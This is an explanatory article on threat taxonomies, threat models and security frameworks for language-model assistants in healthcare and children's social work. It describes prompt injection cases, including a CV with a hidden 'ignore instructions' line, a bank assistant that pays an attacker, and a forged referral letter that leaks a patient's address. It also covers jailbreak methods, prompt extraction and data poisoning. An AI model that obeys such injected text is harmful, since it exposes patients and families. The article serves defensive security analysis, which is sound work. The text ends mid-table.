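# Threat taxonomies and security frameworks for large language models in healthcare and social work

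## What is being protected, and from what

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Hospitals, clinics and social work agencies use these models to transcribe visits, summarize long files, answer patients and draft letters. The material the models process is often highly sensitive, and much of it comes from people outside the service. Security researchers and standards bodies have responded with threat taxonomies, which classify the ways these systems can cause harm, and security frameworks, which set out what operators should do about those harms. Most of the sector-specific work concerns healthcare, with little written specifically for social work.

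### What the models do now

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about AI use, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who are unsure which applications their practice offers. Some 28% used AI to summarise patients' charts, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. The question covered AI in general, so the 72% may include use of tools that are not language models, such as some diagnostic tools.

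The best recent figure for social work comes from England. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports a survey of councils from November and December 2025, in which 79% of the 110 that replied used AI in children's services. Of the councils using AI, 95% had Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, and 53% had Magic Notes, a product for social workers. According to its maker, writing in The MJ, Magic Notes transcribes meetings and writes up case notes, letters and referrals. A council counts towards the 79% whether one team uses Copilot or everybody does.

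Earlier polls counted individual workers. In an October 2024 poll by the trade magazine Community Care, 21% of 713 social workers had used AI tools for daily tasks, according to Stephenson and Samuel's *AI in social work* (2025). About a year later the share was 30% of 861, according to Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*, which dates the first poll to September. Neither poll is likely to be a random sample of the profession, but the increase fits the council survey.

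The tasks are mostly clerical. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, lists transcribing and summarising assessments or meetings, suggesting follow-up actions and retrieving information from case management systems. American social workers named similar tasks to the Moritz Center for Societal Impact at the University of Texas between October 2025 and February 2026. They listed correspondence, reports and documentation.

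### Two invented systems

Neither of the following products exists, but each combines functions that these sources report.

The clinic assistant answers questions that patients type into a clinic's patient portal. For each question, the software fetches the patient's record and some pages of the clinic's own guidance, adds them to the model's input, and sends back the model's answer. Fetching stored documents for the model to use in its answer is called retrieval. The assistant can also book appointments, which makes it an agent, meaning a model that can call tools and act on other systems as well as write text.

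A council's social workers use the children's services assistant to transcribe home visits, summarise case files and draft letters to families, schools and other agencies. It cannot file or send anything on its own, and a social worker reads and approves each draft.

### One request, from microphone to record

Suppose a social worker visits a mother and her two children, then asks the assistant for a note of the visit, a summary of the file since the last review, and a letter inviting the school to a meeting. Her request crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data passes between parts of a system that its operator trusts to different degrees.

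| Stage | What happens | Where untrusted text enters | Where private data leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | A phone records everyone in the room | Anything said aloud will become text | The recording goes to a transcription supplier |
| Transcript | The supplier turns speech into text and returns it | Misheard words, or words under the wrong speaker's name | A copy may stay with the supplier |
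| File store | The assistant fetches notes, reports and attachments | Documents written by parents, schools, police and others | Nothing leaves, if the council runs the store |
| Model | Everything goes into one input, along with the council's instructions | Nothing new, but text from every source now sits together | The whole input travels to the company that hosts the model |
| Draft | Note, summary and letter appear on the worker's screen | Anything the model made up or took over from an outsider's document | Nothing leaves, unless the draft holds a link or image that loads from outside |
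| Record and letter | The worker approves; the note goes on file and the letter goes out | The note joins the file store, and the next summary will draw on it | The letter goes to the school |

The file store is probably the widest opening for attackers. Seventy-one per cent of councils told the Local Government Association that safeguarding files reach them from the NHS, police, schools and other partners as email attachments, and only a quarter had a direct connection to the partner's data. Approved partners could add to care records online in 38% of councils, and parents or carers could in 14%. There are good reasons to let families contribute to their own files, but each of these channels lets someone outside the council write text that a model will later read.

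The last row describes a feedback loop. Once a worker approves a note, it becomes part of the official record, so a false sentence missed in March can be treated as established history in June.

Case material can also leave when a social worker pastes it into a personal chatbot account. The table omits this route because the council neither chose it nor monitors it. Of 155 social workers who answered a survey in Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, 24% had used generative AI without direction from their employer.

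### The vocabulary

A threat is a way someone or something could cause harm through a system. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system that a threat can exploit. For example, the council faces a threat if somebody might email it a forged police report, and the file store has a vulnerability if it accepts attachments without checking the sender.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider or insider can feed data to it or take data from it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term similarly, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Most cells in the last two columns of the table describe parts of the attack surface.

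A threat taxonomy is a set of categories, with rules for assigning threats to them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy covers AI in every sector. They do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because they say this depends on the organisation and the use.

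A threat model, by contrast, is an analysis of one system that lists its assets, data flows, possible attackers and their routes. The table above is only part of a threat model because it lists data flows but not attackers. A father under a no-contact order would seek the data in different rows than a criminal who sells personal data.

A security framework is a set of controls and duties for reducing the threats listed in a taxonomy or threat model. The European standards body ETSI, for example, publishes baseline security requirements for AI systems. In English children's services, most councils in the Local Government Association survey (74%) had usage guidance for staff, but few (4%) had an AI strategy specific to children's services.

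### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only the people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that information stays accurate and nobody alters it without authority. Availability means that the system works when people need it. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise any of these three properties.

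At the clinic, confidentiality fails if the assistant gives one patient another patient's test result. In the AMA survey, patient privacy was the only factor that more physicians expected AI to harm than help. In children's services, a letter the model drafts to a mother's violent former partner might include the address of the refuge where she now lives. This could happen without an outside attacker if the address was in the file given to the model and a hurried worker approved the draft.

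Integrity is lost when a chart summary omits a penicillin allergy or a case summary omits a police call-out. Both summaries would still read well, so the omissions are hard to notice.

Availability is lost when the clinic assistant goes down on a Monday morning and messages about chest pain sit unread. It is also lost when the children's services assistant returns a blank page an hour before an emergency hearing, leaving the worker to read 400 pages herself. An attacker could cause the blank page by planting text that makes the model return empty output, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

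For generative AI they add a fourth goal for attackers, misuse, which means getting round the owner's limits on what the system may produce. They leave out failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, which is sensible for a taxonomy of attacks but narrow for healthcare and social work. A misheard sentence damages a child's record as much as a planted one does, and Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* warns that uncaught errors could reach the courts. The definition of a threat allows for such accidents because it uses the word "something".

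### Prompt injection, and why it works

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives inside a document, page or image that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model reads it. The example would be much the same if a social worker gave a model a parent's emailed statement.

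The weakness lies in how the model takes in text. Before the children's services assistant produces a summary, its software joins the council's instructions, the worker's request, the transcript and the attachments into one long sequence. The model handles this as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly estimates the probability of the next one given all those before it:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

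Some of these tokens came from the council and some from a stranger's PDF, but the formula has no variable for who wrote them. The software can put labels around the PDF's text, and developers can train a model to give more weight to the operator's instructions. However, the labels are tokens too, and the training changes probabilities without guaranteeing that the model will ignore instructions in the PDF. Those instructions can therefore steer the output just as the council's can.

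Prompt injection is related to an older software problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar because in both, data and instructions share a channel. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection can be prevented. Programmers can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. No equivalent exists for current language models, and he doubts that one will come. He and Vassilev's team agree on the mechanism, and neither promises full protection, so they differ mainly on what the comparison leads developers to expect. The security project OWASP puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models.

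### The other basic attacks

Jailbreaking is the use of prompts to get around restrictions on a model's output. The attacker is usually the user, so the risk is greater for the clinic assistant, which is open to any patient, than for a tool that only staff can use. Someone might ask the assistant to play a character who has no rules, or spread a forbidden question over several harmless-looking messages. Vassilev and colleagues also list translating the request into a less common language that the model can process but its safety training may not have covered. A clinic with many migrant patients can hardly treat a message as suspicious because of its language. Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, since a hidden instruction in a document may contain a jailbreak.

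Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model is trained on or retrieves from, so that its answers change. Training sets for large models come from across the web, and an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed domain that a published dataset still points to and fill it with false material. Tampering with a retrieval store is easier. Someone who can edit the clinic's guidance pages could change a dose, and the assistant would give the wrong dose to every patient who asked about that drug. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data and classify the corruption of a retrieval store as indirect prompt injection, citing work in which a single crafted document was enough. The wider sense is more useful for the two invented systems, because a clinic or council controls its own file store but rarely has any say in how a supplier trained the model.

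Private data can leak from the model itself or from its input. Models memorise fragments of their training text, and a prompt with the right opening words can make them reproduce a person's name with an email address or telephone number. Material in the input is often easier to extract. In some tests that Vassilev and colleagues review, a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation, recovered over 60% of developers' hidden instructions. Similarly simple requests can extract retrieved records. Injected text can also make a model with web access put private details into a web address that the attacker controls, and opening that address sends the details to the attacker.

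The damage these attacks can do depends on whether the assistant has excessive permissions. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, August 2023) describes a bank's assistant that can both read a customer's transactions and move money. An attacker sends the customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in its reference line. When the customer asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant reads the line and pays the attacker. If the assistant had read-only access, the instruction could have corrupted an answer but not moved money. Similarly, if the clinic assistant's login opens every patient's record, one successful injection may expose them all.

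In his later article, David C repeats two developers' rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The clinic assistant could come fairly close to this, with access only to the record of the patient who is asking. The rule is much harder to follow for the children's services assistant, because a summary of the file has to draw on both a father's statement and the mother's confidential disclosures, so both reach the model in the same input. Applying the rule strictly would forbid the summary. The council can still restrict what happens after the model has read everything, above all whether any text can be sent outside the council before a person has checked it.

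## Taxonomies built from reviews of the literature

Many threat taxonomies for language models start from published papers. Reviewers search databases, discard irrelevant papers, note the attacks that the rest describe, group similar attacks and name each group. Other researchers can repeat the search if it is described well. Grouping and naming depend much more on judgment, and most disagreements between taxonomies come from these two steps.

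### From 2,217 references to 52 threats

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) document the early steps of their review unusually well in *LLM in the Middle*. They reviewed attacks on systems built around language models in any sector, following PRISMA, a set of guidelines for systematic reviews. They searched four databases by pairing terms for language models with terms such as "jailbreak", "prompt injection" and "backdoor", and found 2,217 references.

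They removed 214 duplicates, then excluded 1,487 papers on their titles and 80 on their abstracts, which left 436 to read in full. They dropped 106 of these for lack of substantial discussion and 93 as only loosely relevant, a part of the screening they call subjective. They also excluded 81 reviews. That left 156 papers, and 42 more from the reference lists brought the total to 198.

For each threat, they recorded the attacker's goal, the target, the entry point, the knowledge an attacker needs and the kinds of system at risk. They named 52 threats, six that arise during development and 46 during operation. They define their groups but do not explain how they decided whether two papers described the same threat. For example, they list prompts that ask the model to play a role separately from prompts that disguise a forbidden request, although they gave both the same severity scores. A reviewer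 who wanted a shorter list could reasonably have merged them.

### Hamid and Brohi's review of healthcare

Hamid and Brohi (2024) produced a taxonomy, a threat model and a security framework from one literature review, *A Review of Large Language Models in Healthcare*. They searched Google Scholar, PubMed, ScienceDirect and the ACM Digital Library for papers from the previous five years. They looked first for uses of language models in healthcare, then for papers on threats and weaknesses, and kept those that "best suited the healthcare setting". They don't report their search terms, paper counts or criteria for suitability, so another team could not repeat the selection or tell what it excluded.

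Hamid and Brohi's taxonomy sorts uses of language models mainly by whether the model is generative, such as ChatGPT, or discriminative, such as BERT. Generative models write text token by token, whereas a discriminative model estimates P(y | x), the probability of a label y, such as "urgent", for a given text x. They assign conversation, translation, scheduling, discharge sheets and bills to generative models, and diagnostic support, treatment recommendations and risk assessment to discriminative models.

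This division is weak because a generative model can also classify a message by writing the word "urgent". Information extraction appears on both sides of the scheme. The clinic assistant would belong to one branch when it answers a question and to the other when it suggests a test, although the same model does both. What the model can read and do matters more for security.

The threats come in six groups.

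| Group | Examples | Harm that Hamid and Brohi foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Finding out whether a record was in the training data; reconstructing training text | Attackers use leaked data to manipulate patients |
| Data manipulation | Poisoned training samples; backdoors, which are hidden triggers for a wrong output | Altered records, wrong treatment, deaths in the worst case |
| Bypassing security measures | Jailbreaking | Harmful answers, or information the model should withhold |
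| Model manipulation | Indirect prompt injection, including through images or copied text | Changed records, medicines or diagnoses |
| Availability attacks | Denial of service; tasks that occupy the model for hours | Delayed treatment |
| Attacks on requests and responses | Altering, blocking or padding messages on their way to or from the model | Wrong diagnoses, longer waits |

The groups overlap. Backdoors appear under both data manipulation and model manipulation, and virtual prompt injection appears under both data manipulation and attacks on requests. This is partly because exfiltration is a result and jailbreaking is a method, so one attack can be both. Most entries are attacks, and vulnerabilities appear mainly as the reason an attack works. For example, an attacker can extract training text because models memorise it.

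Hamid and Brohi also draw a threat model, which shows attacks on the language model and on the requests and responses it exchanges with users. They call it high-level, and it covers healthcare as a whole. A particular clinic could not use it to identify which of its staff, suppliers or patients' relatives might attack it, or by what route.

Their security framework follows a message through the system. Software checks who the user is, encrypts the connection, masks personal details, filters the prompt for suspicious patterns and cuts or summarises anything too long. It also limits the number of requests, for example to 15 an hour. Access controls protect the training data, as does differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. On the way out, software filters the response and resends any lost parts. Firewalls and spare copies on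 other servers help keep the system available.

Some of these measures don't match the threats assigned to them. Hamid and Brohi list encryption as a defence against prompt injection and jailbreaking, but encryption only stops outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit. It doesn't stop a patient from typing a jailbreak, or protect against a document that already contains a malicious instruction when it arrives. Cutting long prompts may keep the service running, but it may also remove important clinical information, such as a patient's penicillin allergy.

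The paper does not test any part of its framework and leaves a trial in a simulated healthcare setting to future work. Its own experimental evidence is a conversation in which ChatGPT 3.5 answered questions about hacking a healthcare system. The figures it quotes, such as backdoor success rates of 90% and 97%, come from other teams' experiments.

### Sorting by time, aim and target

Other reviews classify much the same attacks differently. Some use the categories of an existing framework, including a healthcare review organised by Google's Secure AI Framework. Others address a different sector, including one that presents a taxonomy of fifty attacks for education.

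Some taxonomies sort threats by stage of a system's life cycle. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh (2024), in *Generative AI in Medical Practice*, divide the cycle into data collection, model development and implementation. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, use two phases, before and after a health system puts the model into use. The first phase includes data poisoning and model poisoning (direct tampering with a model's parameters). The second includes prompt injection and adversarial inputs, such as a forbidden question spelled with lookalike Cyrillic letters. The paper separately lists the consequences of such attacks, including disclosure of sensitive information.

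Each phase specifies tasks and who should do them, which is an advantage for a hospital. Before launch, developers document where the training data came from, the hospital's IT security team verifies this and tests for backdoors, and a clinical governance committee oversees tests of the model's reasoning. After launch, four layers of defence apply: access control, screening of inputs, checks on outputs, and a clinician's approval for high-impact actions such as changing a record.

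Goh and colleagues place data poisoning before launch, but a clinic keeps editing the guidance pages its assistant retrieves, so somebody could poison them long afterward. Goh and colleagues also list excessive permissions as a consequence of attacks, although the clinic grants those permissions before any attack. Their article is a viewpoint that doesn't describe a literature search, and they say the framework still needs validation in real health settings.

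Moia and colleagues sort 52 threats by the main type of damage each one does. They label 17 as confidentiality (C), 28 as integrity (I) and seven as availability (A). NIST treats misuse as a separate attacker goal, but Moia and colleagues count it under integrity because, they argue, a jailbroken model no longer behaves as its developers intended. The three categories fit the way security teams already work, but they are very broad, and more than half of the threats fall under integrity.

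*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024; first released as a preprint in 2023) classifies attacks mainly by their target, which can be the user, the model or a third party. It also labels each attack by whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The taxonomy covers only attacks through prompts and responses, and excludes training backdoors and break-ins to the servers.

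The researchers tried several attacks on GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. In one, they inserted an instruction to answer wrongly before a question about the capital of Spain, and the model answered Lisbon. This illustrates prompt tampering, an attack on the user in which somebody alters the user's message on its way to the model. If the user had typed the same words, it would have been prompt injection, which their taxonomy classifies as an attack on the model. The model receives identical text in both cases, so an investigator who has only the text cannot tell which category applies.

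### One referral letter under four schemes

Suppose a patient has moved to get away from a former partner, who sends the clinic a forged referral letter. The letter contains an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI system reading it to include the patient's current address in the booking confirmation. The clinic's AI assistant reads the letter with her record, books the appointment and sends the confirmation, including her address, to the supposed referrer.

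| Scheme | Category for the hidden instruction | Category for the revealed address |
|---|---|---|
| Hamid and Brohi | Model manipulation | Data exfiltration, although this group mostly concerns training data |
| Goh and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, after deployment | Sensitive information disclosure, listed as a consequence |
| Moia and colleagues | Instruction manipulation, an integrity threat | User data exfiltration, a confidentiality threat |
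| Derner and colleagues | Prompt injection against the model, or prompt tampering against the user | Information gathering, although they define this as an attack on training data |

Goh and colleagues' scheme handles the letter best because it lists threats and consequences separately, so the letter gets one label from each list. Hamid and Brohi's grouping has two labels on the same list that could apply, and no rule for choosing between them.

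Moia and colleagues classify attacks by the main type of damage, which points to confidentiality here because the attacker wanted the address. However, their description of integrity attacks also includes obtaining sensitive data from the model, so a careful reader could choose integrity. If the hidden line only started a chain of steps, a third category, "multi-stage exploit", might fit better. In every case they would record the entry point as an indirect prompt, so a clinic that logged this field would still know how the attacker got in.

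The target is harder to settle because the letter changed the model's behaviour, altered the input to a booking that a legitimate user had requested, and harmed a patient who may never have used the assistant. Derner and colleagues' definitions give some support to treating the model, the user or the patient as the target.

The choice of label can affect what a clinic fixes first. Moia and colleagues scored every threat with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (0 to 10). User data exfiltration scored 3.1 (low) and instruction manipulation scored 7.6 (high). Under a second method, OWASP's risk rating, both were high. A clinic that used only the first method could therefore treat the forged letter as minor or urgent, depending on which label staff chose. Two clinics' counts of confidentiality incidents would also be hard to compare if one clinic had filed such letters under integrity.

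### What makes a taxonomy sound

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) surveyed taxonomies in information systems and found that researchers there had also developed them largely ad hoc. The paper proposed a method that researchers still use in 2026.

In this method, a taxonomy consists of dimensions, such as "when the attack takes place", and each dimension has at least two characteristics, such as "before deployment" and "after deployment". *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), which applies the method to data visualisation, states the central requirement that every item has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The categories overlap if an item has two, and the taxonomy has a gap if it has none. The forged letter shows an overlap in Moia and colleagues' scheme and probably a gap in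 Derner and colleagues', where no entry quite covers an address taken from a live record.

One remedy is to give each question its own dimension. The letter would then be an indirect injection (cause) through an incoming document (way in) that disclosed an address (result) after deployment (time). This removes most of the conflict, but an event could still have two results, as it would if the letter had also made the assistant delete an allergy from the record. The taxonomy would then need a further rule, such as recording only the more serious result.

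The method also requires researchers to state the taxonomy's purpose. Before creating any categories, they choose a "meta-characteristic", a general property that follows from that purpose and guides the choice of all other characteristics. A hospital buying a model has good reason to sort threats by phase, because it needs to know what to check before signing. Sorting threats by entry point is more useful to a team investigating a leak. Goh and colleagues' scheme suits the hospital better than the team, and no scheme is likely to serve both equally well.

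Finally, researchers need a rule for when to stop. They work in rounds, either deriving categories from examples or starting with categories and looking for examples. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026), a taxonomy of programming errors, lists typical conditions for stopping. Researchers must have examined all the items or a representative sample, and must not have added, merged or split anything in the last round. They also judge whether the taxonomy is concise, comprehensive and easy to extend, whether it distinguishes items well enough to be of interest, and whether it explains enough about them. These judgments are subjective. According to *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work* (2023), Nickerson and colleagues considered the search for the best taxonomy intractable and claimed only that their method makes the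 result more transparent and robust.

Derner and colleagues' stated aims come closest to these criteria. They wanted mutually exclusive, comprehensive and intuitive categories, an aim they took from an analysis of earlier cyber-attack taxonomies. They give no stopping rule, though, and neither do Hamid and Brohi or Goh and colleagues. The method section of Moia and colleagues' review has rules for choosing papers but none for deciding when the list of threats is finished. Their text also refers to attacks numbered I47 and I50, but the integrity list ends at I28, so they probably merged or renumbered entries late in the work.

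### Agreement between classifiers

Whether categories overlap in practice is something researchers can measure. They give two people the same descriptions of events, ask them to sort the events separately, and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of events on which the two agree, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

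κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two nurses sort 100 events into confidentiality and integrity, and each uses both labels half the time. They would both choose confidentiality by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both choose integrity in another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5. If they actually agree on 80 events, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

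The correction for chance agreement matters most when one category dominates. If each nurse labelled 90 of the 100 events as integrity, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A scheme that places most attacks under integrity could easily produce this result.

None of the four taxonomies reports a kappa or any other measure of agreement between raters in its account of how the material was chosen or sorted. Moia and colleagues say that their severity scores reflect their own interpretations, but a reader cannot tell how much another team's scores would differ. Two members of a hospital's security team could find the worst overlaps between categories by independently classifying fifty short descriptions of events. A low kappa would be a good reason not to compare incident counts between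 hospitals, but a high one wouldn't prove that the categories were useful, since two people can consistently agree on a poor distinction.

### Published attacks and actual incidents

A review can show which attacks researchers have described and, where the underlying papers include experiments, that an attack worked under certain conditions. This saves anyone analysing a particular system from having to think of every attack from scratch. A review can also reveal neglected subjects, provided the search was wide enough to have found any work on them.

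A taxonomy built from a literature review cannot show how often an attack happens. Moia and colleagues cite 25 works on model poisoning and two on user data exfiltration, but poisoning is not necessarily the more common problem in clinics. A researcher can poison an openly available model on a university computer and publish the result, while a clinic that leaks an address has strong reasons to keep the details private. The search terms also affect the counts, because a query built around attacks is unlikely to find many papers on misheard transcripts or letters sent to the wrong person, however common these are.

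Attack success rates don't measure how many attackers target hospitals. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which an attack over several turns raised the average rate at which ten models revealed hidden material from 17.7% to 86.2%. These percentages are shares of the researchers' own attempts. The likelihood scores in Moia and colleagues' review have a similar limit, because they assume that the target system already has the vulnerability.

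Some taxonomies borrow from one another or from industry lists, so a category that appears in several of them does not amount to several independent findings. Hamid and Brohi took their categories of blocked, altered and padded messages largely from Derner and colleagues' preprint. Derner and colleagues cite an industry top-ten list for the same attacks, and Goh and colleagues take many of their definitions from the 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten. An entry can therefore appear in four taxonomies and still rest on very few observations. To estimate how often such attacks succeed in practice, hospitals and councils would need to record incidents in a common form, along with the number of requests their systems handled.

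## Threat models of a single healthcare system

A hospital needs a threat model of its own system to work out which published attacks could reach its patients' records. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, built one for an assistant much like the invented clinic assistant. Patients and clinicians type questions, and the assistant fetches records, calls outside services and answers. Two papers from 2026 use the same system to examine how an attacker might reach a goal and which defences would make that harder.

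### The data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows where data enter a system, which software handles them and where they are stored. Its elements are external entities (people or outside services), processes (running software), data stores, and the flows that connect them. Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted their diagram from openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots. It has 49 elements, made up of five entities, seven processes, four stores and 33 flows.

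A patient's question enters through the web application, which passes it to a process called the task executor. The executor fetches the patient's record from the healthcare platform. If the question is in another language, the executor sends the text to an outside translator. It can also query a medical knowledge base or outside analysis models. A second process, the task planner, divides the job into steps and sends prompts to the language model, sometimes several times before the answer is good enough. A store called the data pipeline holds the intermediate results. The executor, planner and data pipeline together form the orchestrator, the part that makes the assistant an agent. Two other processes install new versions of the model and monitor its performance.

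The diagram's five entities are the user, the translator, the knowledge base, the analysis models and the outside repository that supplies the model. None of them represents another hospital, a relative or anyone else who sends documents into a patient's record, so the diagram does not cover the forged referral letter discussed earlier. A clinic that accepts letters would have to add a route for them before assessing their risks.

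### Six questions

STRIDE is a checklist whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Question for the analyst | Example from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pose as a legitimate person or component? | An attacker poses as the task planner and sends the model prompts |
| Tampering | Could someone alter data or the way the system behaves? | An injected prompt makes the model give unsafe advice |
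| Repudiation | Could someone act and later deny it? | An attacker deletes the log of a malicious prompt |
| Information disclosure | Could data reach someone with no right to it? | An eavesdropper reads symptoms sent over an unencrypted connection |
| Denial of service | Could someone stop or slow the system? | A stream of complex queries delays answers to doctors |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone gain more access than they should have? | A badly protected key lets an attacker change the model's parameters |

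Analysts choose which of the six STRIDE threats to consider based on the type of system element. Nagaraja and Bahsi follow a scheme from Adam Shostack's book *Threat Modeling* (2014). They check processes for all six threats, data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, data stores for those three and repudiation, and external entities for only spoofing and repudiation.

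How analysts classify an element thus decides which threats they look for. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered drawing the language model as a data store but chose a process, because the model acts on its inputs and because they would not have checked a data store for spoofing or elevation of privilege. If an outside company had run the model, they would have drawn it as an entity. Analysts at a clinic that rents its model would do the same. They would then not check the model itself for tampering, so they would have to look for prompt injection in the flows to and from it.

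The paper publishes its answers for only four of the 49 elements, one of each kind: the user, the flow from the user to the web application, the language model and the data pipeline, so another team could copy the method but not check most of the results.

### Eight trust boundaries

The next step is to draw the trust boundaries. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight.

| Boundary | Inside it | What crosses it |
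|---|---|---|
| User | Patient or clinician | Questions to the web application |
| Healthcare platform | The platform and the patient database | Requests from the web application and the task executor |
| External resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Exchanges with the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Task executor, task planner, data pipeline | Exchanges with the web application, platform, model and external resources |
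| Model interaction | The language model | Prompts and answers |
| External communication | The repository that supplies the model | New model versions |
| Model management | Deployment software and the model store | Data from the repository or the model |
| Logging and metrics | Monitoring software and the log store | Performance data from the model |

These threat models treat every flow that crosses a boundary as suspect and generally assume that components within the same boundary can be trusted. This keeps the work manageable but suits the orchestrator poorly, because a malicious instruction in a translated message crosses one boundary and can then move between the executor, the planner and their shared store. The 2026 papers do examine this case, which they call memory poisoning.

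Smaller zones are possible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a teaching exercise in which students apply STRIDE to an invented Indian platform that holds the records of ten million patients. They draw a separate boundary between the agent and each tool it calls. Separate boundaries make sense for the clinic assistant because its tools differ greatly in the damage they could do. A guidance lookup only returns text, while the booking tool changes the clinic's diary.

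### Three families of threat

Nagaraja and Bahsi sort the threats they find into three groups, using categories from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and from OWASP's list. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic, target the surrounding infrastructure. Adversarial threats target the machine-learning model, for example by copying it or extracting data it has memorised. Conversational threats, mainly prompt injection, work through the text the model reads.

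The division into threat families follows how organisations divide expertise. Security staff know how to filter what enters a web application, while data scientists know how to train a model to reject a malicious prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that the two groups often work apart. They found prompt injection both in the flow from the user and in the model, so a good defence needs both groups. An attacker can also combine threats from different families, for example by stealing a clinician's password and then using the account to inject a prompt.

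The distinction between the second and third families is less convincing. Overloading the model counts as adversarial under the heading "model denial of service", but overloading it with prompts that take a lot of computation counts as conversational. An incident log with these headings would have overlapping categories, like the taxonomies built from literature reviews.

Some dangers fall outside all three families. The 2025 paper assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy and leaves out the risk that staff rely too much on wrong answers. Its threat model would not cover, for example, a summary that omits a penicillin allergy when no attacker is involved. The paper also leaves the risk of poisoned training data to be handled in contracts with the supplier, and it excludes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on an organisation's own data). The 2026 papers include fine-tuning.

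### Attack trees

STRIDE lists threats separately, but a real attack usually needs several steps. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) therefore arranges the threats into attack trees. Each tree has an attacker's goal at the top, such as interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records or disrupting access to them, and the steps that lead to that goal below.

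Steps under an OR node are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one. For instance, an attacker could control what reaches the model by hijacking a user's account, taking over the user's device, using a stolen key, intercepting the user's traffic or being a malicious user. Under an AND node, the attacker needs every step. Poisoning the model requires access to the training data, scheduled retraining and weak checks on the data, so this attack can't work against a clinic that never retrains its model.

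Nagaraja and Bahsi score four risks under the first goal by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20 (4 × 5), corrupted medication advice 16 (4 × 4), unauthorised procedures 12 (3 × 4), and a mix-up of two patients' information 9 (3 × 3). They based each likelihood on the route they judged most feasible. For the first two risks this was prompt injection, because it takes no medical knowledge and no more access than an ordinary user has. They chose the ratings themselves and leave validation by clinicians and security practitioners to future work.

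In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) replaced these likelihoods with scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and added defences to the trees. In these attack-defence trees, each control is attached to the step it is meant to make harder. Every path has a set of preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, such as injecting the prompt. They join the two with a "sequential AND" because the preconditions must be met first.

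### The exploitability formula

The paper uses version 3.1 of CVSS. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, but most of the known software flaws that Nagaraja and Bahsi use for comparison have scores in the older version. The part of the score that measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, from FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that maintains the system, defines the four factors. The paper assumes throughout that harm stays within one system's security authority, and it uses the privilege weights for that case.

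| Factor | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.20 |
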